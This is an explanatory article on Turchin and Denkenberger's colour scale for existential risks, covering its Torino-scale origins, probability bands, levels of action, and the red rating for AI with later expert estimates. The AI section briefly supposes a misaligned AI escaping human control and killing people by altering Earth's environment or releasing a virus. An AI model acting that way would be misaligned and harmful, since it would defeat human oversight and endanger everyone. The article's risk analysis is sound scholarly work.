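# Turchin and Denkenberger's colour scale for global catastrophic and existential risks

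## Why the authors wanted a colour scale instead of probabilities

An existential risk is one that could end humanity or drastically limit its potential. Common examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, supervolcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and powerful artificial intelligence. In *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) proposed a six-colour scale to help people compare these risks. It runs from white for theoretical risks to purple for an immediate emergency. They modelled it on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to tell the public how much concern an asteroid deserves.

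Alexey Turchin, of the Science for Life Extension Foundation in Moscow, had written on the dangers of nanotechnology and engineered pandemics. David Denkenberger, of Tennessee State University, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, had co-written a book and several papers on feeding people after a catastrophe that kills crops or blocks the sun. Their preprint (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2017) dates from December 2017, and the journal *Futures* published the paper on 10 January 2018 in a special issue edited by Adrian Currie. Many papers in the issue came out of the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, which the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk organised in 2016. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh explain in their introduction to the issue, *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, that both the conference and the issue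 were meant to broaden the field and connect it with other kinds of expertise.

### Extinction as the reference point

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh use the wide definition of existential risk, which covers both human extinction and the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Turchin and Denkenberger start from much the same definition but set it aside because, they argue, loss of potential and suffering have "rather arbitrary and unmeasurable definitions". Ageing, for instance, could count as one of the worst forms of both.

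Turchin and Denkenberger base their scale on human extinction risk, the risk that all humans die and no future generations exist. Brain emulations, human minds running as software, count as future generations. They place civilisation collapse and global catastrophe below extinction. After a civilisation collapse, a small group of survivors must rebuild from scratch. A global catastrophe kills at least one billion people or about 10% of the population. They place the end of all life on Earth and the destruction of every civilisation within reach above extinction. Their chart also includes risks of vast suffering, but they mostly leave these out of scope.

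Extinction also sits in the middle of this range. The larger disasters include it, and the smaller ones can lead to it. Turchin and Denkenberger put the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction at no less than 1%, and the chance that a collapse of civilisation becomes an existential catastrophe at 10%. These are rough judgements. Just before giving the 1% figure, they quote the climate scientist Luke Oman, who put the chance that a severe nuclear winter would leave no survivors at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, which is a hundred to a thousand times lower. The further disasters a catastrophe might set off could account for some of the gap, but Turchin and Denkenberger do not derive the 1% figure. Choosing extinction gives them a clear definition but does not make its probability any easier to measure.

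### What the Torino scale does

Richard Binzel, a planetary scientist at MIT, created the Torino scale, and the International Astronomical Union adopted it in 1999. It gives a possible collision within the next hundred years a whole number from 0 to 10 and one of five colours: white (0), green (1), yellow (2 to 4), orange (5 to 7) or red (8 to 10). The number depends on the probability of the collision and the energy it would release. In NASA's table, a chance of 1% or more of localised destruction scores 3, and a similar chance of regional devastation scores 4. Red is for collisions that are certain to happen.

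By May 2025 only two asteroids had reached level 3 or higher. One was Apophis. On 24 December 2004, Yeomans, Chesley and Chodas (2004) estimated in *Asteroid 2004 MN4 Update* that it had about a 1.6% chance of striking Earth in April 2029, which put it at level 4. Three days later, two astronomers found Apophis in archival images from March 2004. According to MIT's *Near-Earth Asteroid 2004 MN4*, the longer record of its orbit ruled out the 2029 impact and lowered the rating to 0.

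The other asteroid is 2024 YR4. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs its history for NASA. The asteroid went from level 1 to level 3 on 27 January 2025, when three monitoring centres agreed that the chance of an impact in December 2032 had passed 1%. The estimate peaked at 3.1% on 18 February but was below 1% by 20 February, so the asteroid left level 3. *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026) reports that observations by the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026 ruled out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least a century. The asteroid's peak probability was higher than that of Apophis, which reached 2.7%, but its rating was lower because it is only about 60 metres across, while Apophis is about 335.

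Turchin and Denkenberger credit this model with inspiring their wide probability bands. The Torino scale, they write, has five probability intervals, each two orders of magnitude (a factor of a hundred) from the next. That is only partly right. The five colours are zones on a chart with two axes, and several of the borders run diagonally, as the authors themselves mention elsewhere in the paper. With *E* for the energy in megatons of TNT and *p* for the probability, the border between white and green lies where (log₁₀*E* + 1)/3 + (log₁₀*p* + 2)/2 = 0. The probability at which the colour changes therefore depends on the size of the impact:

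| Colour | Impact of 100 megatons | Impact of 100,000 megatons |
|---|---|---|
| White | below 0.01% | below 0.0001% |
| Green | 0.01% to 1% | 0.0001% to 0.01% |
| Yellow | 1% to 99% | 0.01% to 1% |
| Orange | never | 1% to 99% |
| Red | 99% or more | 99% or more |

The description nearly fits the larger impact, where each step is a factor of a hundred up to 1%, but it does not fit the smaller one, where orange does not appear. The authors borrowed the spacing that the Torino scale has at one very large size of impact. This suits their purpose well enough, because the basic version of their own scale also holds severity fixed, at human extinction.

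A bigger departure from the Torino scale is that Turchin and Denkenberger rate a whole class of events, such as all asteroids, known and unknown, or all nuclear wars that could end in extinction. The Torino scale rates one object, and astronomers revise the rating as observations arrive. Besides the few famous cases, about 60 objects had reached level 1 by the time of ESA's *Newsletter February 2025* (2025), and further observations had returned them all to 0. Two months of telescope work settled the rating of 2024 YR4, but no comparable programme could settle the colour of synthetic biology, which will mostly change when experts change their minds.

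### The case against plain probabilities

When they announced the paper online, Turchin and Denkenberger cited the claim that humanity has a 10% chance of dying out in a nuclear war as typical of existing practice. They first question what such a number means. On the frequentist reading, a probability is the share of many trials in which an event occurs. Human extinction can happen only once, so it has no frequency, and no series of cases could show that the 10% is wrong. Past survival is also a poor guide, because of what Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom call the anthropic shadow. A catastrophe that kills all its observers leaves nobody to count it, so any observer's record makes such events look rarer than they are.

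This is an argument against one interpretation of probability, since someone who treats a probability as a degree of belief can put a number on a one-off event without contradiction. Turchin and Denkenberger grant that the technical literature can partly overcome these difficulties, but object that the fixes would make a communication tool too complicated. That is a fair objection, but a colour that stands for "between 0.1% and 10%" raises the same question about what the percentage means and only hides it from the reader.

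Turchin and Denkenberger's argument from the scarcity of data is stronger. Astronomers have a historical record of impacts and can calculate the paths of particular asteroids, but for most technological dangers there are only expert opinions, many of them contradictory. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey produced an estimate of 19% for human extinction in the 21st century, which Turchin and Denkenberger cite as an example of meaningless precision. It would be hard to defend 19% against 15% or 25%. They also complain that such estimates often come without confidence intervals, and the intervals can be enormous. The risk analyst Garrick calculated, with 90% confidence, that the frequency of asteroid strikes that would kill at least 10,000 people in the contiguous United States is between once in 1,900 years and once in 520,000 years.

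Wide bands are a sensible answer to false precision, and the paper's best argument for something like a colour scale. Planners seldom need an exact figure anyway. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest that an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting would call for nearly the same preparations as one with a 25% chance. But their scale puts the border between orange and red at 10%, so the two would get different colours and different recommended levels of effort. Garrick's range spans a factor of more than 270, which is too wide for a single band covering a factor of 100. A range in plain figures would also avoid false precision just as well as a colour does.

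Risks also interact, so the chance that one danger ends humanity may depend strongly on which others occur and when. Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra studied a "double catastrophe" in which a collapse of society interrupts a programme to cool the planet from the stratosphere. Estimating the two disasters separately would leave out the danger of the combination. Risks from AI and synthetic biology may also grow exponentially with the technology, in which case no single annual probability describes them.

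A subtler difficulty is that the probabilities depend on whether near-term extinction can be avoided. If it can't, each risk's probability is only its share among the possible causes of extinction, much as actuaries divide human deaths by cause. If it can, some probability remains for survival, and the estimates require a general model of the future.

None of this is a reason to prefer colours, because an orange label for synthetic biology gives no more information than a percentage would about whether a nuclear war would make an engineered pandemic deadlier, or how fast the danger is growing.

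The last arguments are that a probability leaves out information a decision-maker needs. The Sun will almost certainly become a red giant, but so far in the future that spending money on it now makes no sense. A probability of nuclear war doesn't show whether the war would be a regional disaster, a global catastrophe or the end of humanity. A probability alone also doesn't show whether anyone could prevent the event, or whether the estimate already accounts for attempts to do so.

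Much of this is an argument against badly specified probabilities. "The chance that nuclear war ends humanity within 100 years if nobody does anything to prevent it" specifies the outcome, the period and the assumption about prevention. It doesn't show how much a given effort would reduce the danger, but neither does a colour, unless the people who assign the colour adjust it for that. Turchin and Denkenberger allow such adjustments, but a reader who sees orange then cannot tell whether it reflects a high probability or an adjustment.

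Asteroid specialists had already met this problem with the Torino scale. Binzel (2000), in *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale*, conceded that there is no unique or perfect way to reduce a problem with several dimensions to a single number, and recommended always reporting the date of the encounter alongside the rating. Chesley, Chodas and colleagues (2002), in *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts*, objected that an impact in 90 days and one in 90 years get the same score. They also noted that events of very different seriousness can share a score, while two that are practically indistinguishable can get different ones, as happened with 2024 YR4. In the first days, three centres put its chance of impact at around 0.05%, and their estimates differed by less than 20%, but Borzych found that NASA's centre had rated it 0 and the two European centres had rated it 1.

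Chesley and colleagues proposed a more technical measure for specialists, now known as the Palermo scale, which accounts for the date of a possible impact and how often similar impacts happen anyway. It can rank two asteroids in the opposite order from the Torino scale. In ESA's list of historical cases, 2002 NT7 reached only 1 on the Torino scale but +0.18 on the Palermo scale, where higher means more serious, while 2024 YR4 reached 3 on the Torino scale and −0.43 on the Palermo scale. Both scales are competent summaries of well-measured quantities, but they disagree because they summarise different things. Existential risks have more dimensions than asteroid impacts, and the data on them are far worse.

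### Three audiences

If a range of percentages can deal with false precision, the case for colours has to rest on their readers. Turchin and Denkenberger name three groups of readers. For the public, they want something as simple as the Saffir-Simpson hurricane scale, whose five categories translate obscure wind readings into expected damage to houses and so help people decide whether to evacuate. Personal preparation matters much less for existential risks, so they want the colours to help people decide which prevention projects to donate to and which politicians to vote for.

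Even a simple scale may not have the intended effect on this audience. Binzel revised the wording of the Torino scale in 2005 after critics complained that it was scaring people, which he told MIT News was "the opposite of what was intended".

Turchin and Denkenberger hoped the scale would start a conversation with policymakers about the relative importance of different risks. Citing Bostrom, they believe policymakers tend to overestimate smaller risks, such as asteroid impacts, and underestimate larger ones, such as AI, which the authors rate red. A scale that does not depend on the nature of the danger would let an official compare the two.

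Turchin and Denkenberger modelled their scale on the Torino scale, but they also intended it for a third audience, researchers. They note that the Torino scale was made for the public because professionals already had the underlying data on each object. Chesley and colleagues thought its simplicity was an advantage for public communication but a reason for specialists to use something else. Experts on existential risk have no comparable data, and they come from fields that seldom share methods. Turchin and Denkenberger expected a common set of colours to prompt debate among them. A specialist who wanted a risk moved up or down would have to defend its probability, preventability, cost of prevention and margin of error to people who work on other dangers.

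## How a risk gets its colour

To rate a danger, one estimates the chance that it will cause human extinction within the next 100 years and finds the colour whose interval contains that figure. Each colour also has a short description, a level of effort that society should make, and an indicative risk, a well-known example for comparison. This is the scale as Turchin and Denkenberger set it out:

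| Colour | Meaning | Chance of extinction in 100 years | Level of action | Indicative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | Theoretical | Below 0.00001% | Do nothing | The Sun becoming a red giant |
| Green | Small, needs observation | 0.00001% to 0.001% | Minor tax incentives, deployment programmes | Asteroid impact of Chicxulub size |
| Yellow | Medium, needs some prevention | 0.001% to 0.1% | Major programmes, such as a carbon tax, and major public investment | Supervolcanic eruption of Toba size |
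| Orange | Serious, needs large prevention efforts | 0.1% to 10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war that causes extinction |
| Red | High | 10% to 100% | Rationing, population control, major command-and-control regulation | The AI control problem |
| Purple | Immediate and extreme | Imminent | Extreme war footing, with the economy organised around reducing the risk | A world war about to begin, as in the Cuban missile crisis |

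The Chicxulub impact, 66 million years ago, is associated with the extinction of the dinosaurs. Toba erupted about 74,000 years ago. The AI control problem is how to keep a powerful AI system under human control.

The indicative risks let people say that a danger is about as serious as asteroids without quoting a percentage. Turchin and Denkenberger wanted examples whose probabilities are comparatively well known. Asteroids and eruptions qualify because both have left a geological record. Nuclear war is a poor fit because the estimates they cite for an accidental war between the United States and Russia range from 0.02% to 7% a year, a factor of 350.

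### The levels of action

The levels of action are older than the scale. In *Human extinction risk and uncertainty* (2014), Tonn and Stiefel asked under what conditions humanity ought to act to reduce the risk of its own extinction, and described six levels of action, from doing nothing (Level I) to an extreme war footing (Level VI). Turchin and Denkenberger cite the article with the date 2017.

Tonn and Stiefel worked with lower and upper bounds on the risk over 1,000 years, rather than tying each level to a single probability. They assessed the possible actions under three views of what people owe future generations: "no regrets", "fairness" and "maintain options". Turchin and Denkenberger kept the six levels but gave each one a probability interval over 100 years. This makes the levels much easier to use, but people get the same instruction however much or little they think we owe future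 generations.

The levels also don't reflect what would work against a particular danger. Population control, for example, would do nothing about an asteroid. Supervolcanoes are yellow, which calls for major public investment, but Turchin and Denkenberger report the conventional wisdom that nobody can prevent an eruption. Denkenberger had a paper in the same issue of *Futures* suggesting some ways to try. Asteroids are green, and the authors think a secure food supply would be a cheap and useful protection against them.

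### Why the intervals are so wide

The green, yellow and orange intervals each span a factor of 100, which allows for the large errors in the estimates and for one danger overshadowing another. Red spans only a factor of ten because Turchin and Denkenberger wanted finer resolution among the most serious risks.

Turchin and Denkenberger think their two asteroids need nearly the same preparations, but the asteroids fall on opposite sides of the 10% border between colours. In their table, the response to a 5% chance of extinction is something like the Manhattan Project, while the response to a 25% chance is rationing and population control.

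Real asteroid planning partly supports the example. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) advises space agencies on how to respond to asteroid threats. Its *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* (2018) sets the threshold for planning a space mission at a 1% chance of impact within 50 years, for objects larger than 50 metres. Both asteroids in the example would pass it. The threshold for preparations on the ground is 10%, for objects larger than 20 metres that might hit within 20 years, and only the asteroid with the 25% chance would pass it. Ground preparations start later because by then astronomers can work out which regions are in danger.

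The 1% threshold fits the scale less well, because it falls in the middle of orange. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues warnings for objects larger than 10 metres when the probability of impact is above 1%. In January 2025, an estimate of 1.3% for the asteroid 2024 YR4 led the United Nations to notify all its member states, which the Global Challenges Foundation describes as the first notification of its kind. An estimate of 0.2% would not have met the criterion. These thresholds are for asteroids far too small to threaten humanity, so the percentages don't carry over to extinction. But they do show that planners treat these two probabilities differently, while the scale would give both the same colour.

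### How smaller catastrophes enter the scale

Most familiar dangers would probably leave survivors, so their place on a scale of extinction risk depends on the chance of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that it then leads to extinction. Turchin and Denkenberger give the second probability as at least 0.01 for a global catastrophe and 0.1 for a collapse of civilisation. They don't write out the multiplication, so the "implied" columns below are a check on their ratings and not figures from the paper.

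| Danger | Chance this century | Multiplied by | Implied chance of extinction | Implied colour | Colour in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% shortfall in world food production | 63% | 0.01 | 0.6% | Orange | Orange |
| Full-scale nuclear war | 10% | 0.1 | 1% | Orange | Orange |
| Natural pandemic that kills 10% of people | 10% | 0.01 | 0.1% | Border of yellow and orange | Yellow |
| Global warming that kills a billion people | 1% | 0.01 | 0.01% | Yellow | Yellow |
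| Supervolcanic eruption | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.01% | Yellow | Yellow |

A regional nuclear war, a large eruption or extreme weather in several farming regions at once could cut the world's harvest by a tenth. Turchin and Denkenberger put the chance of such a food shortfall at about 1% a year, which makes the chance of at least one in a century 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Multiplying this by 0.01 gives about 0.6%, assuming that every shortfall kills a tenth of humanity. Turchin and Denkenberger write only that a shortfall could do so. If one in ten did, the result would be just under 0.1%, and the risk would be yellow.

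Asteroids need no conversion because Turchin and Denkenberger estimate the probability of an extinction-level impact directly, at 0.0001% a century, which makes the risk green. They put the probability of an impact that would cause a global catastrophe at 0.01% a century, so the ratio between the two is 0.01, the same ratio they use elsewhere.

The multiplication fits all the published colours, though only just for pandemics, and is probably close to how Turchin and Denkenberger reasoned. But their second reason for including smaller catastrophes is that the public and policymakers would react to them much as they would to extinction, since the danger to their own lives is similar. If that were the whole argument, there would be no reason to multiply by 0.01, and the food shortfall, at 63%, would be red.

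The conversion also gives weight to a billion deaths only because they might lead to extinction. Someone who cares mainly about people now alive would count the death of a tenth of humanity as a tenth as bad as the death of everyone, not a hundredth. A 10% chance of a pandemic that killed that many would then count as much as a 1% chance of extinction, which is well inside orange.

### Dangers rated without conversion

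Turchin and Denkenberger rate two other technologies orange because they might kill everyone directly. They put the chance of extinction from nanotechnology at 1% this century, mainly from "grey goo", runaway machines that copy themselves. For synthetic biology, they imagine a terrorist state or independent biohackers releasing many engineered viruses at once, perhaps hundreds. Their chart places this at 1% to 10%. They rate it higher than nanotechnology partly because the capacity could arrive within ten to thirty years, before the other technologies become dangerous. That is a reason for concern, but the figure of 1% to 10% doesn't follow from it.

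Turchin and Denkenberger adjust some colours at the bottom of the scale by hand. False vacuum decay is a hypothetical event in which empty space changes to a lower-energy state and the change spreads at the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. They put the chance that a particle accelerator triggers it at far below one in 100 million, which would make the risk white. But they rate accelerator experiments green, because they argue that future machines may be more dangerous and that the decay could destroy other civilisations too. Natural vacuum decay would be just as destructive, but it stays white because it is extremely rare and nobody could prevent it.

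Gamma-ray bursts are green on the scale. A close one might kill nearly everything down to three kilometres below the surface, but this should happen less than once in a billion years.

### How sensitive the ratings are

The intervals are wide enough that uncertainty about how likely a nuclear war is doesn't change its rating. A chance of 0.02% a year comes to about 2% a century, and 7% a year comes to more than 99%. Multiplied by 0.1, these give 0.2% and almost 10%, so the whole range is orange.

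The rating depends much more on the 0.1. Luke Oman estimated the chance that a severe nuclear winter would cause human extinction at 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. Combined with a 10% chance of war, that gives a chance of extinction between 0.001% and 0.0001%. The first is on the border of yellow and green, and the second is the same as the paper's figure for asteroids. The recommended response would shrink from a Manhattan Project to something like minor tax incentives.

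Oman estimated the effects of one scenario, a nuclear winter caused by 150 million tonnes of soot. Turchin and Denkenberger also consider a new arms race, attacks on nuclear power plants, giant cobalt bombs, and the trouble survivors would have rebuilding. These could well make extinction more likely than Oman thought, but these added factors would have to account for 99.9% of the danger to raise his higher figure to 0.1.

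Luisa Rodriguez studied the next step, from collapse to extinction, for the Forethought Foundation. She thought extinction within about a generation was very unlikely even after a catastrophe that killed 90% of people, wrecked infrastructure and caused a nuclear winter. Her best guess was that extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. The survivors would live in many scattered groups, and all of them would have to die out for humanity to go extinct. If there were 800 groups of 10,000 people, each with a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of losing all of them would be 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. This assumes the groups' fates are independent, and a disaster that struck many of them at once would make extinction more likely.

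Rodriguez left out second catastrophes and centuries of stagnation, which matter a great deal to Turchin and Denkenberger. They worry that survivors would lack easily accessible fuels and minerals, or that a new endemic disease would keep populations small. Some of these problems could lead to extinction much later, but people who survive without ever rebuilding an industrial civilisation are not extinct. Turchin and Denkenberger describe the 0.1 as the chance of an "existential catastrophe", which is broader than extinction, their chosen reference point. If the chance of extinction after a collapse were 0.01, nuclear war would be on the border of yellow and orange.

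In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risk with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about short-term political and economic questions. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, compared the superforecasters' median estimates with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). The colours in brackets come from applying Turchin and Denkenberger's intervals to these figures.

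| Danger | Superforecasters, by 2100 | Ord, by 2120 | Turchin and Denkenberger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% (yellow) | 3.3% (orange) | Orange |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% (yellow) | 0.01% (yellow) | Yellow |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% (yellow) | 0.1% (border of yellow and orange) | Orange |
| All risks together | 1% (orange) | 16.67% (red) | Red |

The figures are not strictly comparable, because the tournament counted a fall in population below 5,000 as extinction, while Ord estimated the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is a broader category. Still, the scale's intervals are wide enough to give both estimates for natural pathogens the same colour, even though they differ by a factor of more than five. The wide intervals don't help with engineered pathogens, where the estimates differ by a factor of 330. The estimates for nuclear war are close together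 but lie near a border between two colours.

### Urgency and expert judgement

Turchin and Denkenberger allow urgency to raise a risk's colour, because a probability over 100 years doesn't show how soon anyone has to act. They judge urgency by when prevention has to happen, which may be long before the catastrophe. They reserve purple for "now", when a catastrophe has begun or could begin at any moment. If action is needed within about five years, the colour may go up one level. They also describe a horizon of two or three decades, but don't change the colour for it.

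Turchin and Denkenberger give climate change as an example of a danger that could approach certainty in less than a century if nobody prevents it. They also point out that cutting emissions now would help even if extreme warming came only at the end of the century. Raising global warming one step for urgency would make it orange, but they leave it yellow. When a reader of their online announcement objected that some kind of warming problem seemed likely this century, Turchin replied that the accumulated toll of 2 to 6 degrees of warming could be very large. But he thought a global catastrophe should be more like a single event, since otherwise cancer would count as one too.

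Purple is assigned differently from the other colours. The Cuban missile crisis is the example of purple because nuclear war could have started at any moment. Yet even if a nuclear war were certain to start, the factor of 0.1 would give it a 10% chance of ending humanity, which is only the border of orange and red. Turchin and Denkenberger knew of no purple risks when they wrote the paper. A large asteroid on its way to Earth or an extinction-level pandemic that had already begun would be purple.

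Turchin and Denkenberger are wary of raising colours too readily, because there will always be some smaller but more urgent problem that could take priority over long-term dangers. But they think a short, intense effort, such as the response to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, need not take much away from long-term work.

Turchin and Denkenberger give no formula for preventability or for links between risks, and expect the rules to develop as people use the scale. If nobody knows a risk's probability, experts can choose its colour by the level of action they think it requires. A colour chosen this way is based on the experts' recommendation, so it can't also be used as independent evidence for that recommendation.

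Turchin and Denkenberger also hope that experts will come to agree on the colours. The 2022 tournament suggests that this will be difficult. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that four months of discussion, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views. Disagreement within one interval would not matter for the scale, but the gaps can be large, as they are for engineered pathogens.

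### The total risk

Turchin and Denkenberger also rate all the dangers together as red, and they give six reasons. There are about ten main classes of global catastrophe, and the number is growing. The tools of destruction are becoming cheaper, especially in biotechnology. The world is divided and spends a trillion dollars a year on weapons. Most governments ignore existential risks. Humanity's technological power is starting to rise rapidly, and prevention matters most at this stage. Finally, there are probably dangers that nobody has thought of.

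These reasons to worry don't add up to a probability of at least 10%. Turchin and Denkenberger conclude that some kind of global catastrophe will most likely happen in the next 100 years. With their minimum factor of 0.01, even if a global catastrophe were certain, the chance of extinction would be only 1%, which is orange. The superforecasters also put the total extinction risk at 1%, and they gave a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity about a 9% chance of happening this century.

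Adding up Turchin and Denkenberger's figures for each danger gives a total closer to red. Without AI, the total is roughly 4% if synthetic biology is at the bottom of its range and 12% if it is at the top. It passes 10% only if synthetic biology contributes more than about 7.5%. With AI included, the total is red if AI has at least a 10% chance of causing extinction, because the total cannot be smaller than any of its parts.

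## Why artificial intelligence was rated red

AI is the only single danger that Turchin and Denkenberger rate red. Their three-sentence entry points to work by Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and others on non-aligned AI, meaning a powerful system whose goals conflict with human interests. They call this "widely recognized as the most serious X risk" and add that, in the worst case, an "intelligence explosion wave" could spread from Earth through the universe and stop other civilisations from appearing. They give no probability for AI, although they give one for nuclear war, nanotechnology and natural pandemics.

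The claim that AI is the largest risk has held up fairly well. Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), points out that AI accounts for most of Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the coming century. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert attributed about two thirds of this century's risk of such catastrophes to AI if the technology advances rapidly, and about 30% if it advances slowly. But the colours stand for probabilities, not ranks, so AI could be the largest risk and still be orange.

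### AI in the two tables

In their table of colours, Turchin and Denkenberger use the AI control problem as the example of a red risk, which means a 10% to 100% chance of human extinction within 100 years. In a second table, they arrange dangers by probability and severity. They put non-aligned AI in the 1% to 10% row, under catastrophes that destroy all life on Earth. By probability alone, that row is orange. Synthetic biology, which they rate orange, is in the same row but under human extinction.

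Severity could account for the difference. Turchin and Denkenberger allow it to change a risk's colour, and they give factors of 0.1 for a collapse of civilisation and 0.01 for a global catastrophe, but they give no factor for disasters worse than human extinction. If the pattern continued upwards, the destruction of all life on Earth would count ten times as much as human extinction.

This is a reconstruction, not a rule from the paper, but it gives the right colours for the two main cases. Multiplying AI's 1% to 10% by ten gives 10% to 100%, which is exactly the red interval. Nanotechnology, one row lower in the same column, goes from 0.1% to 1% up to 1% to 10% and stays orange. It only just does so, because Turchin and Denkenberger's own figure for it is 1%, which becomes 10%, where red begins.

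Turchin and Denkenberger don't seem to apply a tenfold weight elsewhere. The paper cites an estimate of less than 0.000002% for the chance that one particle collider causes a disaster by producing a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that might convert ordinary matter on contact. They write that this figure should make the risk white, even though the event would kill everything on Earth. A tenfold weight would put the upper limit just inside green. They recommend green for accelerator experiments as a whole, but partly because somebody should monitor them.

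A severity weight also changes what red means. After the multiplication, "10% to 100%" is no longer a probability, but an official who looks up red in the table of colours will conclude that AI has at least a 10% chance of ending humanity. In Turchin and Denkenberger's other table, the chance is no more than 10%, and perhaps as low as 1%. In their worst case, AI would stop civilisations from appearing elsewhere. That would belong one column further up, where the same pattern would give a weight of 100 and a result of up to 1,000%.

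AI doesn't obviously belong in the column for all life on Earth either. Ó hÉigeartaigh describes a scenario that would fit, in which a misaligned system indifferent to human survival kills people by changing the Earth's environment on a large scale. But an AI that used an engineered virus against people would leave most other species alive. That would count only as human extinction, with no extra weight, and the rating would return to orange.

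AI is an awkward choice of example because its probability is not well known. Turchin and Denkenberger say that expert estimates of AI risk sometimes range from "inevitable" to "impossible". A listener who heard that something is "as dangerous as AI" would therefore learn mainly that the speaker is worried.

### Choosing the colour by the effort required

Experts can also rate AI red without a numerical estimate, by choosing the colour that matches the level of action they think it requires. In their forum announcement, Turchin and Denkenberger write that people know how much prevention the most serious risks need, even though nobody knows their probability.

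They compare this with updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that looks best in advance across all the situations it might face, instead of revising its probabilities after each observation and then deciding. The comparison is loose, because in the theory's usual form the agent still weighs those situations by how likely they seemed at the start.

AI is rated red because experts think it calls for drastic regulation, so citing the rating to justify that regulation is circular. The colour is a convenient way to pass on the experts' advice, but it can't settle disagreements among experts about AI.

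Turchin and Denkenberger's defence is that the right level of prevention often depends little on the exact probability. This is plausible over a modest range of probabilities, but it can't be right over the whole range from impossible to inevitable, because their own action levels rise with the probability, from doing nothing to rationing. Anyone who concludes that AI needs a red-level response has already decided that the low probabilities are wrong.

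People can also agree on the probability and disagree about the response. Around New Year 2026, Denkenberger ran a set of polls on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Quick polls on AGI doom*, about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do). Denkenberger asked for the lowest chance of doom at which developing it would be unacceptable. The median answer was 1%, but one commenter argued for 80%, on the grounds that even an AI that took power away from people might end poverty and ageing, and that a pause in development might become permanent. Only five to seven people answered, so the median means little, but a disagreement this wide is still a problem for a method that treats the required action as known.

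The action for a red risk is rationing, population control and major command-and-control regulation, which uses direct orders and prohibitions instead of milder measures such as taxes or subsidies. AI policy in 2026 included some direct orders. In June the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, and the European Union's powers under Article 93 of its AI Act were due to take effect in August. A red-level response would be closer to the worldwide halt to the race for superintelligence that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for.

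### Estimates since 2018

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) warns that there is no scientific way to determine the odds and that "doom" means extinction to some people and something milder to others. Both warnings apply to the estimates below.

*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) summarises a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the AI figure from the 2022 forecasting tournament. Hadshar describes a 2023 project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, some of them concerned experts and some sceptics, who were mostly superforecasters. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*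 (Klainerman, 2026) reports personal estimates, including one by Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The colours come from applying Turchin and Denkenberger's intervals.

| Who | Outcome and period | Estimate | Colour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | Orange | Hadshar |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | Extinction this century | About 3% | Orange | Saeri and colleagues |
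| AI researchers, 2023, median | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | 5% | Orange | Kauk |
| Ord, 2020 | Extinction in the coming century | 10% | Border of orange and red | Ó hÉigeartaigh |
| AI researchers, 2023, mean | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | 16.2% | Red | Kauk |
| Concerned experts, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | Red | Hadshar |
| Geoffrey Irving | Extinction, no date | About 50% | Red | Klainerman |

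The survey of AI researchers appears twice because its median is orange and its mean is red. A minority of very high answers pulls the mean up. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, which covers every colour from white to red. Ó hÉigeartaigh reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents to the same survey, depending on the wording of the question, gave extinction or an equally bad outcome at least a 10% chance, which is high enough for red.

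The sceptics' and concerned experts' estimates differed by a factor of 170, but they fall in neighbouring colours because the sceptics' 0.12% is just inside orange. Kauk notes that the superforecasters' estimate in the 2022 tournament was roughly ten times lower than the experts', but it is still orange. The intervals are wide enough that much of the disagreement doesn't change the colour. Disagreement over whether the risk is above or below 10% still matters, because the recommended response changes there from a Manhattan Project to rationing.

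The scale is based on extinction alone, but several of the red figures also cover other outcomes. A permanent loss of human control is a large part of what people fear from AI. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has spoken of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. These are not estimates of extinction, so they cannot justify a red rating under the paper's rules.

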